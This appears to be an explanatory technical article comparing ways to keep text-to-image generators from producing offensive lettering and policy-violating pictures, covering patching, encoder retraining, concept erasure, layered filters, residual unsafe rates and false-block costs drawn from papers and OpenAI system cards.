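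Patching works best on short text. In the experiments, patching replaced up to eight words at a time, but some pictures lost letters or whole words. Even if it handled long text well, it would not suit an infographic with dangerous instructions. The harm lies in the text as a whole, and replacing it all with stars would leave a useless diagram, so the system should refuse the request. Like Safe Latent Diffusion, patching doesn't change the model's weights, so it can protect a hosted service but not a model that people download.

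### Methods borrowed from other problems

Kumar and colleagues wanted a generator safe to release openly, so they looked for a way to change the model itself. They started with three existing methods, none designed for text in images.

AURA comes from work on language models. It treats each neuron, a single unit in a layer, as a toxicity detector and measures the chance that a random toxic prompt activates the neuron more than a random harmless one does. A chance of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't help tell toxic prompts from harmless ones. AURA damps every neuron above 0.5, and the higher the chance, the more it damps the neuron. For image generators, Kumar and colleagues used each neuron's peak activity across all denoising steps.

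Safe-CLIP retrains the CLIP encoder on 165,000 examples, each with a safe and an unsafe version of a picture and its caption. Some of its training losses move unsafe captions and pictures towards their safe counterparts, and others keep the safe ones where they were. Kumar and colleagues tried ten weightings of the text losses.

They also tried Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), but only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, because they considered it incompatible with SD3. Version 1.4 could hardly write text even before ESD was applied, so the test is weak evidence of how ESD would affect a model that can spell.

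None of the methods separated offensive from harmless words well. AURA on SD3 misspelled harmless messages such as "spread joy", and turned some insults into gibberish while leaving others in place. Safe-CLIP also misspelled harmless text and left some insults legible.

In one AURA experiment, Kumar and colleagues damped the toxicity-related neurons only in layer 10, the same layer that Staniszewski and colleagues found in SD3. At the strongest setting, the character F1 score fell by about the same amount for harmless words (from 90.0 to 72.0) as for offensive ones (from 92.6 to 73.9). The layer determines the words, but it evidently doesn't separate offensive words from others in a way that this method can use. Patching doesn't need that separation, because it replaces all the wording and relies on the filter to identify what is offensive.

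### Retraining the text encoder

Kumar and colleagues then developed their own method, which teaches the text encoder to treat an offensive word like a harmless one. For each offensive word in their ToxicBench dataset, they asked GPT-4 for a harmless substitute close in meaning and spelling, so "scumbag" became "stuff bag". They checked the substitutes with a toxicity classifier, and GPT-4 replaced any that were still classified as toxic.

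Training uses two copies of the encoder. One copy, M\*, stays frozen and encodes the prompt with the harmless word. The other, M̂, encodes the same prompt with the offensive word, and training brings its output closer to the frozen copy's. The loss is based on cosine similarity, which in its usual form is

L = 1 − cos(M̂(x_offensive), M\*(x_harmless))

Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that the frozen encoder places "a sign that says stuff bag" at (1, 0), and the copy being trained initially places "a sign that says scumbag" at (0.6, 0.8). The cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. If training moves the offensive prompt to (0.96, 0.28), the loss falls to 0.04. The rest of the generator then receives almost the same signal for both prompts and should draw "stuff bag" for either.

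The researchers had also tried pushing offensive words away from their old positions without assigning new ones, but that loss was about a billionth, too small for stable training. They expected a nearby partner to limit the damage to other words because it keeps the required movement short.

The loss has no other protection for harmless words. It covers only offensive prompts and their substitutes, so it doesn't penalise the encoder for changing how it handles OPEN or LUNCH. An encoder shares its weights across all words, so changing how it handles offensive words can easily change how it handles others. Safe-CLIP and Unified Concept Editing both include terms to prevent this.

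SD3 normally uses two CLIP encoders and the much larger T5. Kumar and colleagues retrained both CLIP encoders and left out T5, because it could have supplied the offensive word by another route. T5 makes a noticeable difference to lettering, according to raters' comparisons of SD3 with and without it, although Kumar and colleagues describe its contribution as marginal. Using this method would therefore make the model somewhat worse at spelling, even before any retraining.

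The evidence for intervening in the text encoder is also thin. In the main text of their paper, the researchers write that AURA worked best there, but in the appendix they favour the attention layers, and their figures support that choice. Damping the attention layers lowered the F1 score for offensive words by 36.9 points, compared with 33.5 points for the encoder. The loss for harmless words was nearly the same.

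### How selective the retraining is

Kumar and colleagues report that their method degraded offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text. They measured this by n-gram distance, the number of edits between the requested word and the closest run of words in the picture. The distance rose by 2.05 for offensive words (from 1.00 to 3.05) and by 0.75 for harmless ones (from 1.70 to 2.45). The test words were new to the encoder, so it had learned more than a list of specific words.

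The F1 scores in the same results lead to the opposite conclusion.

| Method and model | Harmless words, before and after | Offensive words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained encoder, SD3 | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |
| Safe-CLIP, SD3 | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 |
| AURA, SD3 | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 |
| AURA, FLUX | 99.3 → 96.0 | 97.4 → 95.8 |
| AURA, Infinity | 77.8 → 64.7 | 76.1 → 64.9 |
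| ESD, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 |

A good method would leave the scores for harmless words (middle column) almost unchanged and cut those for offensive words (right-hand column) to nearly zero. The retrained encoder lowered the score for harmless words by 30 points and the score for offensive words by 23.5. With this encoder, SD3 reproduced offensive words more faithfully than harmless ones. Safe-CLIP was more selective by this measure, lowering the scores by 24.2 points for harmless words and 32.9 for offensive ones.

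The two measures can rank images differently because the F1 score penalises extra text and the n-gram distance does not. Suppose a user asks for a sign that says OPEN and the model draws OPEN DAILY. The n-gram distance is 0 because the requested word is there. For the F1 score, recall is 1 because all four requested letters appear, but precision is 0.44 because only four of the nine letters on the sign belong to the request, so F1 is 0.62. If the model draws OPAN instead, the n-gram distance is 1 and F1 is 0.75. The misspelled sign therefore scores better on F1 but worse on n-gram distance.

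The retrained model may therefore still write many harmless words correctly but surround them with extra letters. Ordinary edit distance, which counts extra letters, fits this explanation because it rose by about the same amount for both groups, 4.65 for harmless words and 4.56 for offensive ones. If so, the method spoils requested words somewhat more often when they are offensive than when they are harmless. But the harmless pictures still suffer, because a shop that wants a sign saying OPEN can't use one covered in stray letters.

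The search for the best training settings was no more encouraging. Kumar and colleagues list 13 combinations of training length and learning rate. In eight of them, offensive words scored higher on F1 than harmless words after training, and in the other five, the gap in favor of harmless words was at most 10 points. If the method were reliably selective, harmless words would score at least slightly higher in most settings.

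The comparison with Safe-CLIP on n-gram distance is also unreliable. For harmless words, the table lists a distance of 1.70 before the change and 1.05 after it, but gives the difference as a rise of 2.75, which is the sum of the two numbers. If the two distances are right, Safe-CLIP brought harmless words slightly closer to what the user requested, and the claim that the new method outperforms Safe-CLIP on this measure needs rechecking.

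A developer would want to know how many harmless signs come out exactly right and in how many pictures a person can still recognise the insult, but neither measure shows this directly. An average distance of three edits would hide most five-letter insults but might leave a long one readable. Kumar and colleagues show one such failure, an obscene phrase that is still easy to recognise after retraining. Having people rate a few hundred pictures would answer both questions better than the automated scores do.

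The method is an interesting first attempt but is not yet ready to build into a product. Adding a loss that keeps harmless prompts in place would be an obvious improvement.

### FLUX, Qwen-Image and autoregressive models

SD3 dates from 2024, and the generators that write text best today have larger text encoders and different layers. No one has published a test of Staniszewski and colleagues' patching or Kumar and colleagues' retraining on offensive text in FLUX, Qwen-Image or an autoregressive model. Other research on these models gives some idea of what to expect.

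The patching technique itself should also work on FLUX and Qwen-Image, because both use joint attention. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) describes copying text signals from one FLUX.2 run to another to study how the model uses a reference picture. *Training-Free Occluded Text Rendering via Glyph Priors and Attention-Guided Semantic Blending* (2026) presents a method that changes keys and values at a few attention sites in FLUX to improve lettering partly hidden behind objects. Both show that developers can make this kind of change without ruining the picture, though neither experiment was about safety.

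It is much less certain that a single layer chooses the words in these models. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched FLUX and two other generators for the blocks that carry six kinds of content, including celebrities, copyrighted characters and unsafe scenes. (A block is a group of layers that the network repeats.) Instead of patching every block in turn, they measured how much each word of the prompt adds to each position in the picture:

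c_ij = ‖Σ_h a_ij^h v_j^h W_o^h‖

Here a_ij^h is the attention that position i gives to word j in one of the block's parallel attention units, or heads. The value v_j^h carries the word's information, and W_o^h converts it into the same form as the picture's signal. A word with high attention but a tiny value contributes little, so this measure is more informative than attention alone. To test the result, the researchers gave the highest-scoring blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" instead of "the Batman walking through a desert", and checked whether Batman still appeared in the picture.

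How widely content was spread across blocks varied with the model and the kind of content. SANA concentrated most content in a narrow set of blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In FLUX, famous places and copyrighted characters depended on fewer blocks than animals did. The six kinds of content didn't include words drawn in the picture, but the same measure would be a quick way to choose which blocks to patch first.

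Another experiment suggests that FLUX.1 spreads the handling of wording across many of its 57 blocks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, disturbed the blocks one at a time. Sample pictures still contained the requested "hello world" in almost every case. Only the first block was essential for following the prompt, and the last one mainly affected image quality. When they removed all the blocks between the first and the twentieth together, the pictures no longer matched the prompt.

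This test shows that the other blocks can make up for noise in one of them, whereas patching shows whether a clean substitute in one layer can outweigh the original in all the others. If many blocks carry the word, substituting it in only one will probably not change the text in the image. A developer should therefore expect to patch several blocks in FLUX.1, which would change more of the picture.

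The layer numbers from SD3 can't be reused for FLUX.1. *Breaking the Lock-in* (2026) reports that the roles of the blocks in FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 don't match one to one. *TexTailor* (2026) reports that in both models, removing the prompt from the early blocks does the most damage, so those blocks are a sensible place to start looking for the right layers.

In FLUX.2, replacing only the tokens of an offensive word might leave its meaning in place. The prompt passes through a vision-language model with 24 billion parameters, which wraps the user's request in a fixed template of instructions and can store the request's meaning in the template's tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports that 92 percent of the image's attention to the text goes to the template rather than the user's words, and that Qwen-Image behaves similarly.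 Patching all the text keys and values, as Staniszewski and colleagues did, should avoid this problem.

Retraining CLIP probably won't work for FLUX.1, FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image. *SHIFT* (2026) explains that FLUX.1 gets its word-by-word information from T5 and only a single summary of the prompt from CLIP. Even if a developer retrained CLIP perfectly, T5 would still pass on the letters of an insult, or at least fragments of it. FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image have no CLIP encoder. The same training loss would work on any encoder in principle, but nobody has measured how much harmless writing it would damage in a larger one.

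Kumar and colleagues tested only one of the borrowed methods, AURA, on newer models. On FLUX, it lowered the F1 score for offensive words by only 1.6 points. ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion now also run on FLUX.1. In a test by Yang and colleagues with 854 sexual prompts, the unprotected model produced 207 unsafe pictures, compared with 48 after ESD and 46 with Safe Latent Diffusion. Researchers could therefore repeat the ESD test on written words with a model that can spell. The results on SD3 give little reason to expect Safe Latent Diffusion to do better with words on FLUX.

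Autoregressive generators are the least explored. Infinity, which builds a picture from coarse to fine, takes in the prompt through cross-attention, so a developer could store and replace its text keys and values much as in SDXL. It is unknown whether a few layers determine which words appear in the picture. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that attention in Infinity concentrates on the first token, while in the diffusion models studied it concentrates at the boundary between text and image and in the corners of the picture. A search method tuned on diffusion models may therefore pick the wrong layers in Infinity. AURA lowered Infinity's F1 score by 13.1 points for harmless words and 11.3 for offensive ones, so it was no more selective there than on SD3.

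A generator built into a chatbot, such as the one in GPT-4o, has no separate encoder to retrain, and only the provider has access to the weights. But the provider can have the chat model suggest different wording for a sign in the image to the user, who then knows about the change and can object.

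## Combining the layers and measuring what gets through

A provider that runs its own generator can filter the request, change the model and check the resulting image. The main measure of how well these layers work together is the residual unsafe rate, the share of all requests in a test that end with a violating image reaching the user. This rate depends on each filter's recall, how often the model makes violating images, and whether the filters miss the same ones.

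### When two filters miss the same picture

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 gives enough figures to work this out. The company ran 3,112 prompts designed to produce violating images, let the generator make an image for each one, and then checked which layers would have stopped it. The automated grader classified 685 of the images as violations. OpenAI reports the totals in the table and the 60 images that only the prompt layer caught. The other numbers are calculated by subtraction.

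| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image layer alone has a recall of 87.3 percent and the prompt layer 77.2 percent. Together they catch 658 of the 685, or 96.1 percent, and 27 get through.

If the two layers made their mistakes independently, the expected number of joint misses would be

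685 × (87/685) × (156/685) ≈ 20

The actual number is 27, so the misses overlap. The prompt layer caught 78 percent of the pictures the image layer caught, but only 69 percent of those the image layer missed. Some harms are probably hard to recognise in both the wording and the picture, and a gap in the written policy would affect both layers. The evidence for overlap is modest, though, because a link this strong would appear about one time in 20 even if the layers were independent.

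An operator can't reliably estimate the combined miss rate by multiplying the filters' individual miss rates, because the filters may miss the same violations. Three filters that each miss 10 percent of violations would together let through one in 1,000 if their errors were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same violations.

### Fewer bad pictures, lower recall

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and uses tools before it draws. The first run of the same prompts in this mode produced too few violating images to measure recall well, so OpenAI ran them again until it had 6,944 images. Of these, 464 were violations. The image layer caught 357 and the prompt layer caught 222. Together they caught 406 and missed 58.

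Recall therefore fell from 96.1 to 87.5 percent, which sounds like a much weaker safety system, but users would have seen about the same share of violating images. Let G be the number of images generated, V the number that violate the policy and U the number of violations that no layer catches. Then

U/G = (V/G) × (U/V)

or, in words, residual unsafe rate = production rate × miss rate.

| Mode | Production rate | Miss rate | Residual unsafe rate |
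|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.87% |
| Thinking | 6.7% | 12.5% | 0.84% |

The difference between the last two figures may be due to chance. Instant mode had only 27 misses, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.3 percent.

Scaled down to 3,112 pictures, thinking mode would have made about 208 violating images, compared with 685 in instant mode, and 26 would have got through, compared with 27. Almost all of the reduction in violating images came from pictures that the filters could have stopped anyway. The remaining violations seem to have been hard to catch, especially for the prompt layer, whose recall dropped from 77.2 to 47.8 percent. This drop may be partly because thinking mode can add material from the web.

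OpenAI attributes the lower production rate to training the thinking model to turn a bad request into a safe one. The card reports no weight editing of the kind that erases a concept, but the formula applies to any method that lowers the production rate, including such an edit.

Suppose an edit to the instant model removes half of its 685 violating pictures. If it removes caught and missed ones evenly, about 13 get through instead of 27, and the residual unsafe rate halves. If it removes only pictures that the filters would have caught, 27 still get through and recall drops to about 92 percent, although the filters haven't changed. A developer should therefore test an edit with the filters running, because testing the edited model alone can show a large improvement even when just as many violating pictures reach users.

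The filters would have blocked 21.1 percent of the attempts in instant mode but only 5.8 percent in thinking mode, so thinking mode would have given more people a picture they could use.

OpenAI's summary figure, "safe output", is the share of images that either break no rule or get blocked. It is 99.1 percent for instant mode and 99.2 percent for thinking mode. A system that blocked everything would score 100 percent, so the figure doesn't measure whether the filters are too strict.

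### Results by type of harm

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 breaks the results down by category. OpenAI ran a new set of adversarial prompts on two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, and on Images 2.0. The first three columns show the outcomes of the prompts with Sunburst, and the last two show the share of violating images that reached the user with Flare and Images 2.0.

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Violating image shown | Shown, Flare | Shown, Images 2.0 |
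|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
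| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sexual content and hate have similar residual rates for different reasons. Filters stop nearly nine in ten sexual prompts, and few sexual prompts produce a safe picture. Most hate prompts produce a picture that the grader rates as safe, which leaves much less for the filters to block. Some of those pictures may be unsafe, because automated judges often miss hate that depends on the combination of caption and picture.

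A rough miss rate for each category is the number of violating images shown divided by the total number blocked and shown. It is about 0.6 percent for sexual content and 22 percent for wrongdoing, and 4.7 percent overall. The true rates may be higher, because some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures. The wrongdoing figure is based on very few images. Still, the pattern is plausible, since a filter can recognise a naked body more easily than it can tell whether a picture would help someone commit a crime.

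An overall recall of 95 percent would hide this weakness, just as a single figure for OpenAI's CSAM classifier would have hidden its low recall for Black children. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that detailed figures help an organisation decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human reviewers. In this case, the figures suggest sending doubtful wrongdoing cases to a slower model or a person before putting more effort into detecting nudity.

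### Why no improvement was significant

Sunburst showed a third fewer violating images than Images 2.0 overall, and a quarter as many in the sexual category. Neither drop was statistically significant, nor was the slight rise in the wrongdoing category.

OpenAI used McNemar's test, which suits two systems that have received the same prompts. It ignores every prompt on which they had the same outcome. If the systems are equally good, each remaining prompt is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. When all n disagreements favour the same system, the two-sided probability of such a one-sided result is

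p = 2 × (1/2)ⁿ

Five disagreements give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so it takes at least six to get below the usual limit of 0.05.

The sexual category didn't have that many failures. Its percentages fit a set of 193 prompts in which Images 2.0 showed four violating images, Flare two and Sunburst one. Even a new model with no failures would have differed from Images 2.0 on only four prompts, for a p-value of 0.125. The fall in extremism from 2.56 percent to zero fits a single failure in a set of 39 prompts. Tests with so few failures can't establish an improvement or rule out a large one.

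A larger prompt set would help. If it had three times as many sexual prompts and the rates stayed the same, Images 2.0 would have about 12 violating images and Sunburst about three, which would probably be enough.

Some other changes did pass the test. Overall, both 2.5 versions produced safe images for more prompts and had fewer prompts blocked than Images 2.0. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, and 12 passed, where about three would be expected to pass by chance. The best-supported change is that the model draws more acceptable pictures and the filters block less, as also happened with thinking mode.

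Results from different cards are not comparable. Images 2.0 has a residual unsafe rate of 0.87 percent in its own card (in instant mode) and 1.64 percent in the card for 2.5. The new model, Sunburst, did better than Images 2.0 on the same prompts, but its rate of 1.09 percent would look worse beside the older figure. The prompts changed between the cards, and the safeguards and the grading may have changed too. OpenAI says it has moved from matching images against a list of categories towards judging the risk of real harm. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now also lists a card for Images 2.6, whose results can be judged better or worse only against a baseline tested on the same prompts.

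A fixed set of prompts also can't include everything determined people will try. In October 2026, outside researchers still obtained prohibited nude images from recent OpenAI and Google models, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026).

### Forty million harmless pictures a week

Both evaluations used only prompts meant to cause trouble, so they say nothing about how often the filters block ordinary requests. At OpenAI's scale, even a low rate affects a lot of people. Users create 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Assume that 0.1 percent of these would violate the policy and that the filters wrongly block 1 percent of the harmless ones. Both rates are invented. Each week there are then

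- 4 million violating images and 3,996 million harmless ones
- 3,996 million × 0.01 ≈ 40 million harmless images blocked

If recall on ordinary traffic is the same 96.1 percent as in the adversarial test, the filters also catch about 3.8 million violations and miss about 158,000. In that case, only 9 percent of the blocked images are actual violations.

| False positive rate | Harmless images blocked per week | Blocks that are correct |
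|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 million | 9% |
| 0.1% | 4 million | 49% |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 91% |

These numbers grow as people generate more images. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reported more than 3 billion images a week in September. By November, the same filter with a 1 percent false positive rate would have blocked about 10 million more harmless images a week.

*API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes what may be a false block. The developer requested six images with the moderation setting on "low" and received only an error from the safety system. According to the post's title, ChatGPT always succeeds where the API refuses. One complaint can't show how common such blocks are, or even that this one was wrong, but an evaluation made up only of adversarial prompts would never detect false blocks.

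Adding layers also increases false positives. In the instant-mode test, the prompt layer caught 8.8 percent of violations that the image layer had missed. At that rate, it would stop about 350,000 more of the 4 million weekly violations. If it also blocked an extra 0.5 percent of harmless requests, it would refuse 20 million of them, or 57 for every additional violation stopped. That might be worth it for nude images of real people, but it surely isn't for cartoon gore.

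An operator can also add a layer to reduce wrong blocks, by having a slower model review every image the first filters flag. If that model releases nine in ten of the harmless images and mistakenly releases 2 percent of the real violations, wrong blocks fall from 40 million to 4 million and misses rise by about 77,000. An operator could reasonably accept this for mild categories and still let either filter block an image without review for the worst ones.

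The residual unsafe rate is harder to measure on ordinary traffic than on a test set. Under these assumptions, about one image in 25,000 is a missed violation. A reviewer who checked 10,000 released images and found no violations could conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.03 percent, which would still allow 1.2 million violating images a week. To find 30 misses, the reviewer would have to examine about 760,000 images. An automated grader can examine most of them, but it will miss some of the same harms that the filters miss.

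Reports from the public can add some of the missing cases. OpenAI attaches provenance metadata to its images and embeds an invisible watermark, which for Images 2.5 is Google DeepMind's SynthID. If someone reports an abusive image, OpenAI can use these to check whether its generator made it, and can add the case to its tests.

### Nine defences and five filters on one model

OpenAI's figures come from one company's closed system and don't cover weight edits. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested internal defences and filters on the same open model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. They collected 6,432 prompts in 14 categories, from explicit pornography to company logos. GPT-4o rewrote the prompts to make their meaning clear, and people checked the categories. The researchers then discarded prompts that didn't produce the intended content in Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX.

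Two pictures were generated for each prompt, and the prompt counted as a failure if at least one was risky. This makes the failure rate per prompt higher than the rate per picture. If the two pictures were independent, a failure rate of 79 percent per prompt would correspond to about 54 percent per picture. A small vision-language model graded the pictures by checking for the risky elements that annotators had listed for each prompt. It was right 91.8 percent of the time.

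The first three defences in the table steer the model during generation, the next three edit its weights directly, and the last three retrain it. Lower is better in every column. FID measures damage to the model's other pictures in the experiment that covered the first four categories together. Copyright and politics had separate experiments.

| Defence | Porn | Violence | Disturbing | Illegal | FID | Copyright | Political |
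|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 74.2% | 85.2% | 73.7% | – | 82.6% | 91.4% |
| Negative prompt | 85.9% | 24.5% | 48.6% | 39.4% | 15.8 | 56.7% | 66.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 87.4% | 17.9% | 39.1% | 32.2% | 14.9 | 64.6% | 64.4% |
| Safree | 87.9% | 23.2% | 47.0% | 34.1% | 17.6 | 54.5% | 67.1% |
| UCE | 61.8% | 37.5% | 73.0% | 43.9% | 16.6 | 54.5% | 23.9% |
| RECE | 39.9% | 20.0% | 51.3% | 29.4% | 23.1 | failed | failed |
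| SPEED | 67.0% | 36.4% | 79.9% | 51.1% | 21.8 | 85.4% | 20.1% |
| SafetyDPO | 46.0% | 18.1% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 15.8 | failed | failed |
| MACE | 19.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% | 15.3% | 36.5 | 28.1% | 0.5% |
| TRCE | 3.2% | 11.4% | 29.9% | 40.1% | 12.1 | 15.7% | 5.9% |

"Failed" means the method left the model unusable. No defence did well against every type of content. TRCE nearly eliminated pornography, but 40 percent of the prompts about illegal acts still worked. Safe Latent Diffusion was much better against violence than against explicit pornography.

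MACE has the best results in several columns and does the most damage in the first experiment. Its pictures also match their prompts much less well than the original model's. A model that draws less of what people ask for will also draw less violence, so part of MACE's success may come from a general loss of ability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger protection usually lowers quality. That fits MACE, but TRCE removed more pornography than MACE did with a third of the FID, so the loss of quality depends heavily on the method.

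The researchers then tried five filters on the unedited model. The first was a list of words they compiled for the benchmark's categories. NSFW-T classifies the prompt, NSFW-I checks images for sexual content, and Q16 checks them for inappropriate content more generally. The fifth filter combined the other four. The table shows the share of prompts that still produced a risky picture.

| Filter | Explicit pornography | Terrifying content | Cartoon characters | Political figures | Average of all 14 |
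|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 85.2% | 82.6% | 91.4% | 79.0% |
| Word list | 2.1% | 22.1% | 3.0% | 17.8% | 11.9% |
| NSFW-T | 1.3% | 27.6% | 58.8% | 30.7% | 24.7% |
| NSFW-I | 17.2% | 83.7% | 82.3% | 91.2% | 66.2% |
| Q16 | 83.4% | 25.0% | 79.0% | 75.7% | 51.0% |
| All four | 0.0% | 18.2% | 3.0% | 17.7% | 8.9% |

The paper reports an average of 17.0 percent for NSFW-T, but its 14 category figures average 24.7 percent. In the weapons category, the combined filter let through 18.1 percent and NSFW-T alone only 11 percent. The combined filter blocks whenever any of its parts does, so it can't let through more than NSFW-T alone, and at least one of those two figures is probably wrong.

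The filters' misses overlap far more here than in OpenAI's test. If the four filters had erred independently, about 2 percent of the prompts would have got past all of them, but 8.9 percent did. Adding three filters to the word list lowered the average by only three percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues infer that risk is easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture. OpenAI's results suggest the opposite, since its image layer outperformed its prompt layer in both modes. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark favours prompt filters because they rewrote the prompts to state the risk clearly and chose the word list to fit the categories. The image filters it tests are also old and narrow. An operator that uses a modern vision-language model and whose users write vague prompts should expect results closer to OpenAI's.

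For political figures, MACE and TRCE let through far less than the combined filter, but for cartoon characters, TRCE let through 15.7 percent and the word list only 3.0 percent. The comparison didn't test the filters on harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure their main drawback, which is blocking such prompts by mistake. In Kim and colleagues' tests, NSFW-T wrongly flagged 16 percent of harmless prompts, a rate too high for most products.

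### When to edit and when to filter

Editing the model makes the most sense when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone who runs a copy can leave out the filters. A skilled person can undo most edits, but many people will run the model as they downloaded it. The developer should test how much the edit harms the model's other abilities as carefully as how well it blocks unwanted images, because users have a reason to go back to an unedited version if the new one can't draw hands or follow a prompt.

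On a hosted service, editing is an alternative to filters that the provider already controls. Unlike those filters, editing can change one part of a picture and keep the rest, as patching does with an insult on a sign.

An edit can also reduce the number of harmless pictures the filters block, but only if the operator loosens their thresholds. Suppose an edit cuts the weekly violations in the earlier example from 4 million to 1 million. If the thresholds stay the same, the filters still block about 40 million harmless pictures, and the share of blocks that are correct falls from 9 to about 2 percent. But with a quarter of the violations, the miss rate can rise from 3.9 to nearly 16 percent before more violating images get through than before the edit. Loosening the thresholds that far can let many more harmless pictures through. This assumes that the remaining violations are no harder to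 catch, but judging by thinking mode, they may be.

Concept erasure works well for nudity, but OpenAI's filters already miss the least there. The filters seem weakest on wrongdoing, which is hard to erase because it has no typical look. Erasure also doesn't suit the infographics that worried OpenAI's bioweapons expert, since removing diagrams would ruin the product. For these harms, training the model to transform bad requests looks more promising than erasure.

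Filters are better than weight edits when the policy changes. If a new extremist symbol appears or a court rules on a disputed category, the operator of a filter that works from a written policy can revise the text the same day. A weight edit would need new training or a new calculation, followed by tests for damage to the model's other abilities.

Filters can also use context, such as whether a request comes from a museum's verified account, while an edit to shared weights applies to every user and product. A provider could run several edited copies of a model, but it would soon have more copies than it could test.

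Moderation decisions are easier to record with a separate filter than with an edited model. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free filter that returns a flag and a score for each category and identifies whether the text or the image triggered the flag. An operator can store these results, look up why a user's request failed, and count how many decisions a different threshold would have changed. When an edited model draws a bowl of fruit in place of a nude, the log contains no record of a moderation decision. The user may think the model misunderstood the request, and the operator can't tell how often this happens or which harmless requests the edit spoils.
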